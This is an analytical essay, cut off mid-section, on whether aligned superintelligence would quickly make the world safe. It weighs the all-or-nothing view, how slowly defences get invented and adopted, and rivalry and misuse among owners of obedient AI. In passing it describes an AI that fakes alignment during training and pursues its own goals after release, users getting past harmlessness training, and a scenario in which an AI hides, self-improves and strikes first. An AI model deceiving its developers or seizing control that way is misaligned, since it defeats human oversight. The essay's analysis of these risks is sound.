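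The narrow-target argument would be strong if developers picked an AI's goals at random, since few possible goals involve people at all. But developers train AI on huge amounts of human behaviour, and Grace argues that training produces a different kind of error. A child who draws a face from memory might forget the nose, just as a person who writes down human values from memory might forget boredom. Image generators hardly ever leave out the nose, although they get many small details slightly wrong.

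Grace calls the distance between an AI's values and the intended ones *d*. It doesn't have to be zero, because people's values would probably differ somewhat even after long reflection, and few people would call it a catastrophe if somebody else's reflected values shaped the future. Nobody knows how small *d* must be. She also says it could be very large if an AI understood that it was in training, pretended to have the values its developers wanted, and pursued its own once they released it. If training often produces such AIs, the comparison with faces gives little reassurance.

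People might also survive under an AI that doesn't care about them. In another forum exchange, one participant argued that AIs that could get rich legally would gain little by killing people, who would be no threat to them. On this view, humans might own 0.01 per cent of the universe and still be far richer than today. An opponent replied that humans would eventually have nothing to trade, and that their cities would be worth more as raw material. In both cases people would have lost control of the future, so it is easier to defend the claim that they will either keep control or lose it than the claim that they will either flourish or die.

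A more basic problem is that the narrow-target argument is about what the AI itself cares about, while the outcome with an intent-aligned AI depends on what its operators want. People often want middling things. A government could use a perfectly obedient superintelligence to run a mediocre country, and the narrow-target argument gives no reason to think this unlikely.

### Soares and the definition of success

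Nate Soares of MIRI defends the fourth premise. Soares (2022), in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, sorted possible futures into seven classes, most of which he credits to his colleague Rob Bensinger. He then estimated how likely each class was in several scenarios. In one of them, people never build superintelligence and no aliens interfere. The odds he gave for it convert to these percentages:

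| Outcome | Definition | Chance without superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations | 68% |
| Pretty good | At least as good as filling it with the lives of fairly happy people of 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious "meh" | Worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, with much conscious experience | 7% |
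| Unconscious "meh" | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | Under 0.5% |

Soares thinks a strong utopia is practically certain if people solve every problem of aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want. If they deploy a misaligned superintelligence, he sees about a 90 per cent chance of a universe with little or no conscious experience, and about a 10 per cent chance of something better than nothing. He doesn't expect an extreme outcome in every case, since he thinks a weak utopia is by far the most likely result without superintelligence. He warns that all these numbers are rough and unstable.

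One reader objected that the aligned scenario was good by definition. Another replied that most people would agree about that scenario, and that the real disagreement was about misaligned AI. The second reader took "misaligned" to mean that an AI had permanently seized the future and done something other than exactly what people wanted, whether similar or wildly different. The misaligned scenario therefore includes permanent control by definition. Neither scenario then covers an AI that obeys its operators in a world that nobody controls, which is the case that matters most for later wars and pandemics.

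Some people set the standard for success even higher. A commenter on *P(utopia) is more important than P(doom)* called superintelligence aligned with normal human values "a prima facie existential catastrophe", because normal values probably aren't really good. By this standard, a peaceful and prosperous world that ran on ordinary values forever would be a failure. This makes the all-or-nothing claim easier to defend, but only because it counts many pleasant worlds as failures.

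MacAskill's estimates in Forethought's *Better Futures* are consistent with an all-or-nothing outcome. He puts the chance of surviving this century above 80 per cent but expects a surviving future to be less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. The second figure is an average, so it could reflect either intermediate outcomes or a small chance of a superb future and a large chance of nearly worthless ones.

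Soares also leaves more room for a middle period than his two extreme scenarios suggest. He calls aiming an AGI at a pivotal act the "easy" alignment problem. That act would give humanity as much time as it needs to solve the "hard" problem of aiming an AGI at anything people might want. Even after the hard problem is solved, he thinks an aligned AGI might set up some guardrails and hand many choices back to people.

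### How long can an unstable world last?

Soares also supports the third premise with the instability argument. AGI is software, so its spread is hard to stop, and he thinks that if it spreads much, people will promptly destroy themselves with a misaligned version. The blogger Scott Alexander had earlier made a broader argument in *Meditations on Moloch*. He thought competition would make everyone sacrifice what they value to keep up, unless one superintelligence got so far ahead that it could suppress its competitors for good.

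This is plausible over the very long run. If hundreds of groups could each end humanity in any given year, the world could hardly go on like that for thousands of years. But an unstable state can still last for decades, which is long enough for a catastrophe to happen.

Suppose that in each year of the unsafe period the world has a constant chance *s* of becoming secure, *r* of ruin and *c* of a lesser catastrophe, and that at most one of these happens in a year. The probability that the lesser catastrophe happens before either of the others is then *c*/(*s* + *r* + *c*). With invented values of 8 per cent for *s*, 2 per cent for *r* and 1 per cent for *c*, this is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If *s* and *r* together came to 50 per cent a year, it would be about 2 per cent. In both cases the world eventually ends up either secure or ruined, but even if the instability argument is entirely right,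 a great war could still come first. How much this matters depends on how long the unsafe period lasts.

The instability argument may also be wrong about some middle states. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* proposes aiming for one such state, "viatopia", in which society doesn't yet know its final destination but has the resources, wisdom and flexibility to steer towards a very good one. The proposal doesn't prove that such a society would stay stable, but superintelligence could help it do so, for example by making secret weapons programmes easier to find.

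A less hopeful middle state could also last. Grace wonders how much better than humans AI can be in the areas that matter. If it can be only a little better, people could have aligned AI and a brief golden age of science, but they would soon get better at resisting cleverer advertising, plans would still fail because the world is hard to predict, and conflicts and social problems would remain mostly intractable. She guesses that AI can be much better than humans in these areas, but doesn't think this is obvious.

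### What do AI researchers expect?

The newest survey of AI researchers is weak evidence on whether the outcome will be all or nothing. More than half of respondents favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This suggests alarm, but a researcher could want a slowdown out of fear of mass unemployment as easily as fear of extinction.

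In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how large AI's impact would be by 2040. On average they gave a 35 per cent chance that it would rank as a technology of the century, like electricity, and 24 per cent that it would rank as one of the millennium, like agriculture. They gave only 11 per cent to an impact comparable to the rise of humans, which is the scale the all-or-nothing argument depends on. But the question covered only the size of the impact, not whether it would be good or bad, and some of the weight on smaller impacts must reflect doubt that superintelligence will exist by 2040. In the next round, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the experts thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050, so they do take seriously harms short of extinction.

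Older surveys are more relevant to whether the outcome will be all or nothing. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which researchers divided their probability among five long-run effects of advanced AI on humanity. On average, they gave 24 per cent to extremely good, 28 to good on balance, 17 to more or less neutral and 13 to bad on balance, which leaves about 18 for existential catastrophe. The three middle outcomes together received 58 per cent. A group of the most cited AI researchers gave them 72 per cent, but people who had attended conferences on AGI gave them only 49.

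These averages don't show whether any individual researcher puts a lot of probability at both ends and little in the middle, which is what the all-or-nothing claim describes. If half of a hundred researchers were certain of utopia and half were certain of extinction, the group average would be 50 per cent for each, although nobody would think both were possible. The average would be the same if all hundred thought the two equally likely. Disagreement between optimists and pessimists is therefore not evidence for the all-or-nothing claim.

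Even specialists can confuse the two kinds of spread. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23 per cent. The institute first reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, then corrected its wording after readers objected, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

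In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, about 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes. Of the pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely good ones. Many researchers therefore took both extremes seriously, but they did not necessarily expect an all-or-nothing outcome. Someone who rejects that view could give 10 per cent to extremely good outcomes, 5 per cent to extremely bad ones and 85 per cent to everything in between, and would still be counted among them.

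These opinions may not deserve much weight. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of extinction or similar disempowerment, 5 per cent, as everyone else. This suggests that concerned researchers did not inflate the result, but also that a good part of it rests on very little thought. The respondents were also judging AI in general, without assuming it was aligned. So the surveys show that the all-or-nothing view is not the common opinion among AI researchers, but they can't show whether it is true.

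### The version that survives

The most defensible version of the claim is that if one superintelligence gains lasting control without serious opposition, and pursues a single long-term goal as far as it can, the result will probably be very good or very bad. A world where many people can destroy civilisation also probably can't last for ever. Neither claim implies that safety comes soon after alignment, and the first doesn't apply to rival powers whose AIs simply follow instructions.

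Lesser catastrophes can still matter in this version, because if the future has only two possible endings, anything that changes the odds between them matters a great deal. Suppose that a war during the unsafe period cut the chance of the good ending from 80 to 75 per cent. The expected long-run loss would be as large as that from a five-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction. To dismiss the war, someone would have to show that it couldn't start before safety arrived, or that it wouldn't change the odds.

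## How quickly could aligned superintelligence make the world safe?

Before a defence can protect anyone, people, or an AI working for them, have to invent it, test it, make enough of it and get others to adopt it. For example, the inventors of a lamp that kills airborne viruses need a wavelength that destroys viruses but spares human skin. Somebody must then check that years of exposure don't harm people's eyes, manufacture hundreds of millions of lamps, and persuade schools, offices and airports to install them.

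Suppose, for illustration, that people would need ten years to invent a technology, five to test it, three to build it and seven to adopt it, or 25 in all. If superintelligence cut the invention time to a few days and changed nothing else, the world would still wait 15 years. Doing some of the work at the same time, such as building a factory during a trial, could shorten that wait, but speeding up invention further would save at most a few days.

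### Inventing a defence

The strongest case for speed rests on how fast the supply of AI workers could grow. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse report that in early 2025 the computing power available for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together these trends would allow 25 times as many AI workers each year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would therefore grow far faster than it ever has.

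Progress would grow more slowly than research effort, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and get in one another's way when many work at once. Given both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress at recent rates into ten years would require research effort to rise about 600-fold over the decade. Even in their cautious scenario, it rises about 10-million-fold. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which is still far below the projected increase, and conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

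The self-improvement that Yudkowsky expected, in which AI keeps rewriting its own software, would need no new chips. This loop accelerates only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that it would. How far the loop could run is even less certain. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* draws on various people's estimates of how much more efficient than the brain software could become, but its author conceded in the comments that the real uncertainty was far wider than the model's. A wider range would put more probability on a very dramatic explosion.

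Binder (2026) says in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code by August 2026. But he thought existing systems were not close to AGI, and his attempts to automate his own job had failed.

AI's effect on the speed of research while it still needs human help is a poor guide to its effect once it doesn't. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the research can go at most ten times as fast, however fast the AI is. Once AI can do that tenth too, this limit no longer applies. A company can therefore see modest gains for years and then very large ones.

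### Testing and building it

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that an ideal trial of how fat and protein early in life affect life expectancy would take about 70 years, because researchers would have to wait for the participants to grow old. He also thought that AI might invent thousands of new drugs that would still have to wait for human trials and regulatory approval.

Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, but still had to test it in successive trials in people. A superintelligence would probably pick fewer drugs that fail, but somebody would still have to watch patients long enough to see whether each drug works. This delay can be shorter in an emergency, as when regulators authorised the first covid-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists identified the virus.

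MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could mine old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought designing the remaining experiments. They add that a century of progress could still happen in a decade if some fields were slow, as long as others, such as mathematics and computer science, moved fast enough. That is true of average progress, but safety depends on particular defences, and a hundred years of progress in mathematics wouldn't stop a pandemic if the vaccine were still in trials.

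Manufacturing takes time as well. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. With unlimited money, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, about 30 times as many as were built in 2025. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

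Historical cases suggest how quickly industry responds when a country badly needs something. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with enormous government spending.

Growth could become much faster once robots build robots. Today a company gains little from building a second factory if nobody is free to work in it, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If machines did all the work, the economy could put most of its output into more machines. Using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, Binder estimated that the economy could then double roughly every year, without any new technology. A robot that cost $30,000 and replaced labour costing $30 an hour around the clock would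 pay for itself in six weeks.

Growth would still start slowly, because the world has few such robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double and electricity generation to take about four. The yearly doublings would show in the economy as a whole only after that.

*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder's analyses showed that an industrial explosion is possible but gave very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, since the tables describe what the machinery would permit, not what governments and owners would choose.

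Neither study includes superintelligence. Binder holds technology fixed, and Denain and Rivière assume ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. A superintelligence could shorten both schedules. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for output that doubles every week. They imagine a first stage in which AI directs human workers, a second with machines that copy themselves, and a third with factories that place individual atoms. The fastest growth would come late in that sequence, when the most dangerous years might already be over.

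Governments could build a particular defence without waiting for the whole economy to grow, by diverting existing factories to it, as they did with car plants in wartime. Making a few hundred million lamps would take only a small share of world industry. So a single urgent defence might take a year or so to build, even if general abundance took ten.

### Getting people to use it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish advances in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and how people use those products. Use spreads only as fast as people and organisations can change. Factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after the first power stations opened, because the large gains came only when owners rearranged whole buildings around electric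 motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes can kill people. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's fuller account of his calculation, acknowledges that most economists are cautious too, expecting AI to raise growth by a few percentage points at best.

Binder answers that slow adoption would delay the explosion without stopping it. He calls a few years of diffusion a rounding error, since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also thinks AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, since a company can give them a job without rebuilding itself first. This is a good argument that the economy will eventually be transformed, but it doesn't justify ignoring those few years when estimating how long people remain exposed to a disaster.

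The electricity example is also somewhat weaker for superintelligence, which could design the new factory layout itself and direct the builders. Narayanan and Kapoor were not describing a world that already had such a system. But a superintelligence could not make a parliament trust it sooner. MacAskill expects private companies to hand over work to AI fairly quickly and governments to lag behind, because of data privacy, purchasing rules and doubts about whether an AI may legitimately exercise political power. Governments provide much of the protection against wars and pandemics, and some might refuse outright to let a guardian system operate on their territory.

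Attackers can avoid many of the delays that slow defenders. A vaccine may have to reach billions of people before it protects the world, but someone who wants to release a virus could do it from a single laboratory without a permit.

A software defence, such as a repair to a flaw in a power grid's controls, might take days, not counting adoption. For a defence that needs human trials, new factories and the consent of most governments, three years would be fast and ten would not be surprising. These estimates are guesses, since none of these authors estimated the four delays together, and they could be far too long if factories can assemble things atom by atom.

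### Leaving the rest to aligned AI

Many people who hold the all-or-nothing assumption conclude that we should align AI first and then let it deal with the other dangers. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this plan for many problems. Someone who searches by hand for new drugs today will help patients only until AI does the search far better. They also see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, which will probably come late in the period of rapid progress.

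Leaving a danger for aligned superintelligence to handle fails if the danger arrives first. For example, a group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* places this risk earlier than AI takeover, because it is easier for AI to seize power when powerful people are trying to help. Others could not then use superintelligence to restore the previous balance of power, because the group would control it. People can postpone some other dangers. An agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system, for instance, would leave time to consult superintelligence about who should own other star systems.

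Some solutions are also available only in advance. The United States and China might agree today that whoever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that each would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to share. Similarly, almost everyone in a country might now support rules against a takeover by a tiny group, but those who expect to belong to that group will resist them.

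Slow human processes set another limit. Negotiating a treaty or setting up an institution can take years, and political leaders serve fixed terms, so whoever holds office when superintelligence appears may still be in office for the most important decisions. To illustrate the problem, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a different and much riskier course.

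How quickly aligned superintelligence could make the world safe also depends on whether people use its help. Officials in the United States and Britain who handle sensitive matters can't easily use the best AI models, and leaders already pass over impartial experts in favour of friends and loyal supporters. A president might likewise ignore excellent advice from an obedient superintelligence about how to avoid a war.

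Most of these arguments concern the transition, so they show that people should prepare early, but not that danger continues after alignment. A defender of the plan could accept all of them and still expect safety to follow quickly once superintelligence is aligned and people listen to it. The arguments about treaties and about officials who ignore advice are harder to limit to the transition, because they depend on how quickly and willingly people act, which alignment doesn't change.

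### When to launch

How quickly superintelligence could make the world safe also affects when we should build it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure both disease and ageing. It could also help coordinate efforts to avoid war and counter new bioweapons.

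In his simplest model, people can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400, so they can expect 1,400 more years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

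Bostrom has since stressed that he doesn't call a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The simple model leaves out important factors, including people's reluctance to risk the life they have for a much longer one. In his later models, safety research reduces the risk over time. In many of them, the best course is to hurry to AGI and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers would learn fastest during that pause because they could study the real system. He assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that.

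In his models, death rates fall as soon as a launch succeeds. Yet he expects AI just short of AGI to reduce them only slowly, because treatments need trials and then time to reach the whole world. Superintelligence would face some of the same obstacles. In the simplest model, if people kept dying at the old rate for 20 years after a successful launch, they could expect about 865 more years instead of 1,400, but the break-even risk would fall only from 97 to 95 per cent.

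For lesser catastrophes, those 20 years matter a great deal, but the model represents them only through a death rate. It would include the deaths from a war that destroyed the world's chip factories, but not what humanity might lose later.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of people now alive. He explains in the forum version that he had planned a second analysis of how to minimise existential risk, but set it aside because the text was already so long. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

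An analysis from humanity's point of view would probably favour a longer wait before deploying AGI than one from an individual's. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* takes humanity's point of view and finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational. In such a model, it is best to wait as long as another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by a larger proportion than that year's other dangers would lower it. Someone with 40 years to live has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in a given year, which is a strong reason not to wait. Humanity's yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI is surely much lower, so it has less reason to hurry. The case for waiting would be weaker, though, if a catastrophic setback during the wait made the next attempt at alignment more dangerous. Bostrom gives a related reason to keep any pause short, which is that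 AI slightly less capable than AGI could spread bioweapons or provoke a great war.

Oliver Sourbut objected that Bostrom's paper seemed to offer a false choice between building a superintelligence that can immediately solve almost any problem and having no hope of becoming wiser, more capable or better coordinated. He thinks AI without full autonomy or generality could bring very large benefits, and that each gain in wisdom would make people a little less likely to take a bad gamble. He had read only the abstract, introduction and conclusion, and the body of the paper partly addresses his objection. Bostrom models a world in which death rates fall sharply before anyone launches superintelligence, and finds that the best pause becomes longer, but not dramatically longer unless people care a good deal about the distant future.

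Sourbut's point about wisdom still holds despite this answer. Better forecasting and easier negotiation would make war less likely, even though tables of medical progress would not include them. If limited AI can supply some of the world's defences, part of the delay could be over before superintelligence arrives. Sourbut admits that limited AI might not be enough to counter the spread of cheap weapons, and that perhaps only a superintelligence without rivals could control them.

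### What the delay costs

The danger from a delay depends on its length and on how likely a disaster is in each year. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic setback is *p*, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Nobody knows *p*, so the rates here are only for illustration:

| Yearly chance of a setback | Over 2 years | Over 10 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | About 1% | 4.9% | 14% |
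| 2% | About 4% | 18% | 45% |

An enthusiast for rapid progress might expect a delay of two years, while 30 years is closer to the history of electricity. Someone who expects two years can reasonably treat a setback as a minor worry at the lower rate, but someone who expects 30 should think it almost as likely as not at the higher rate. Much of the disagreement about lesser catastrophes could therefore be between people who agree about how dangerous each year is but expect different delays.

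The table keeps the risk constant until it vanishes, but defences would more likely arrive one by one. If the risk began at 2 per cent a year and halved every five years, the total chance of a setback would never exceed about 14 per cent. A constant risk of 2 per cent a year would reach that total in just under eight years. So the world can avoid most of the danger without becoming completely safe soon, provided that the early defences cover the most likely disasters. The risk could rise before it falls, though, if new weapons spread faster than protection from them.

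### Why the risk has to stay low

A fast drop in risk isn't worth much in the long run if the risk comes back. The philosopher David Thorstad made this point precisely in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), a paper on the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. In his basic model, humanity faces the same extinction risk *r* every century, and each century it survives has value *v*. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 1/*r* centuries in total, including this one, so surviving is worth *v*/*r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which is just a fraction *f* of one century's value.

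If the risk is 20 per cent a century, for example, halving it for this century is worth only half of one century's value. Halving a higher risk would be worth no more, because it would remove more risk but protect a future with a proportionately shorter expected length.

The result is very different if the danger ends. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every later one, halving this century's risk is worth about 1,000 centuries. If the risk stays at 20 per cent for nine more centuries before it drops, the gain is still about 135 centuries. A delay of a few decades therefore reduces the astronomical value only slightly, but that value disappears if the risk never falls.

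The argument that alignment matters more than anything else because the future is so large relies on this drop. But the same drop would also make the loss from a war astronomical, even if the war raised the risk of extinction by only one percentage point. If lasting security never came, both the benefit of alignment and the loss from the war would be modest by comparison. Estimates of the two should therefore make the same assumption about lasting security.

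*Charting the Precipice*, a report by David Bernard for the think tank Rethink Priorities, examines whether aligned AI would bring such security. It breaks the usual case for the overwhelming importance of existential risk into 18 premises, five of which are about what aligned AI would have to achieve. The AI must be able to remove the other existential risks, must stop any misaligned AI that appears later, and must itself stay aligned indefinitely. Bad actors must never control an AI that simply follows instructions, and unforeseen dangers must not defeat the aligned AI.

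Bernard illustrates this by supposing that all 18 premises are necessary and independent. If each had a 75 per cent chance of being true, the whole case would have about a 0.56 per cent chance. At 50 per cent each, it would have a 0.00038 per cent chance. He warns that these numbers shouldn't be taken seriously, because the premises are probably correlated and some may not be needed. For instance, an AI able to abolish the other risks would probably also be able to stop a misaligned rival.

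Bernard's low confidence in the full case is also compatible with a fair chance that aligned AI can keep humanity safe, because several of the 18 premises concern ethics, animals or whether future lives will be good instead. If the five premises about AI were independent and each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, there would be a 59 per cent chance that all five were true. At 75 per cent each, it would be 24 per cent. Bernard doesn't defend any estimate for these five, and he describes his report as closer to brainstorming than to a proof either way.

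Faster invention and larger factories would help meet some of these conditions, such as being able to remove other risks. They would do much less to keep instruction-following AI away from people who would misuse it, since whoever controlled it could also develop and build weapons faster.

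## Could alignment succeed and still leave rivalry and misuse?

Suppose three governments each own a superintelligence that does exactly what its owner wants. One government wants its neighbour's oilfields, another wants to defend them, and the third wants to sell weapons to both sides. A war could start for the usual reasons without any AI going rogue, and both armies would have far better weapons. This world is multipolar, meaning that several rival actors control the most powerful AI, rather than unipolar, where one actor controls it.

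Aligned AI could also improve defence and diplomacy, so a multipolar world would not necessarily be more dangerous than today's. But the AIs' owners would still compete, threaten one another and make mistakes.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, defined as at least 100 million deaths or comparable harm. Misaligned AI could take over. People could use aligned AI to dominate everyone else. A state could start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI. A series of smaller disruptions could weaken society until it collapsed. People could also gradually hand over power to obedient AIs, because anyone who refused would lose out to competitors.

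Alignment by itself removes only the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI. The other dangers can strike long after the first AGI arrives. Safeguards against misuse might work for ten years and then fail because the technology became cheaper or a different government came to power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that aligned AI may help with these dangers. They claim only that alignment isn't enough, which is hard to dispute, but a list of possible catastrophes doesn't show how likely any of them is.

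### Obeying the wrong people

The same philosophers examine misuse more closely in *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025). They argue that anyone who believes a misaligned AGI could overpower humanity should also believe that a person controlling an equally capable aligned AGI could. They define AGI as AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people, so their argument covers superintelligence.

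Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the people whose goals an AI serves its alignment target. If the target is one country's cabinet, nothing in the AI's goals protects people in other countries, or that country's own citizens. But the target could in principle include everyone whose interests matter morally, so they reject the simple argument that aligned AI is dangerous by definition. They still think there is probably a trade-off in practice, because many current methods of making AI more obedient plausibly also make it more useful to people with bad aims.

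Companies train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to poisoners as well as doctors, and harmlessness is meant to prevent such misuse. Users often get round it with cleverly worded requests, and anyone able to retrain the model can remove it cheaply. Constitutional AI is a training method that replaces much of the human feedback with a model's own judgements. Its inventors acknowledged that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

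How an AI responds when its owners change their minds also matters. A statically aligned AI shares its owners' present goals and may keep them after the owners' goals change, while a dynamically aligned AI adopts the new goals. Dynamic alignment makes long, complicated plots easier than static alignment does, because the AI keeps following its owners at every step. But a statically aligned AI can become misaligned as soon as its owners' wishes change.

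This argument is strongest when an AI's owners are the danger, because whoever trains an AI decides what it will refuse. It is weaker for ordinary users, because the evidence about clever requests comes from models far short of superintelligence, and a superintelligence might be much better at recognising when a user is lying. The argument is also not a reason to prefer misaligned AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think misalignment could be catastrophic too, and they recommend better safeguards and, above all, good governance.

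### Is the danger in the power itself?

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental issue is how much destructive power superintelligence gives to whoever has it, not whether humans control it. Deep understanding of nature has both good and bad uses, as quantum mechanics led to both modern electronics and nuclear weapons. Nielsen fears that there may be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity, and that superintelligence would discover it much sooner than people. The claim that such a technology exists is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis.

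Nielsen compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength. A swimmer probably needs strong arms to reach the Olympics, but training only the arms will eventually make the swimmer slower. He thinks something similar happened when developers used human feedback to make ChatGPT polite, because the training also made it hugely popular and so helped to start a race towards superintelligence. Other developers can use the same methods to build AI with fewer limits, and armies will want to. He expects this to happen unless one organisation gains totalitarian control.

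Nielsen also raises an objection to his own view. If someone had told people in 5000 BCE that individuals would one day have 1,000 times as much destructive power, they would probably have expected widespread ruin. Instead, people developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. He replies that it would be foolish to assume governance will improve fast enough this time.

That reply is reasonable, but danger depends on how attacks compare with defences, not just on raw power. A technology that made attacks ten times as strong and defences a hundred times as strong would make people safer. Nielsen's conclusion depends on some attacks continuing to take few resources while the defences against them are slow or impossible, and nobody knows whether superintelligence would produce such a world.

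### If the first attacker wins

Seth Herd, who works on alignment, thinks people can probably build AI that follows instructions. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he expects the people in charge of the first AGI to make it obey them, partly because they like power and partly because obedience seems easier to achieve than good values. He worries that if AI improves fairly slowly, they will struggle to stop everyone else from building AGI too. They would have to sabotage rival projects and then monitor the whole world, and the attempt could fail or start a nuclear war.

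More and more groups would therefore own AGI that could improve itself. Herd argues that sooner or later one of them would tell its AI to hide, build factories underground or far from Earth, make itself smarter, and strike before anyone else did. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, although all would be better off if nobody did. This version has many players and is played only once. Decent people would hesitate to give such an order, so the worst owner would probably give it first.

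The risk of a catastrophic attack depends heavily on the number of owners. Suppose, for illustration, that each owner independently has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of launching one. With five owners, the chance of at least one attack in 20 years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent. With 100 owners, it is about 86 per cent. Herd thinks the world could survive for a while, but not indefinitely, with a handful of superintelligences under different governments, much as it has survived with nine nuclear powers.

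One commenter saw a contradiction: if attacking first wins, the first owner could use the same capabilities for a pivotal act and stop everyone else, but if a pivotal act is too hard, a villain who attacked first couldn't keep control either. Herd answered that a pivotal act can succeed and still be very bloody, so decent owners might delay until somebody worse acted. He has since revised his forecast and now expects the first owners to attempt a pivotal act before AGI spreads, even if it is risky. His new forecast makes a long free-for-all less likely and an early bid for dominance more likely.

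Herd also quotes Eli Tyre on when a pre-emptive act would be necessary. Roughly, either attack must be easier than defence or a lead in intelligence must be decisive, and somebody must be able to develop the winning weapon cheaply or secretly. Tyre and Herd find these assumptions very reasonable. Secrecy looks like the weakest, at least for attacks that require a lot of industry. If a hidden project started with a thousandth of its rivals' industry and doubled every six months while theirs doubled every year, it would need about ten years to catch up, and the rivals' AIs would be looking for it the whole time. A pathogen would need no such industry, so Herd's argument is more convincing for small weapons than for secret robot armies. He made the argument in a short forum post and asked readers to point out its errors.

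### Owners who never ask

A hopeful reply is that owners can ask their AI how to prevent a catastrophe, so they needn't be especially wise themselves.

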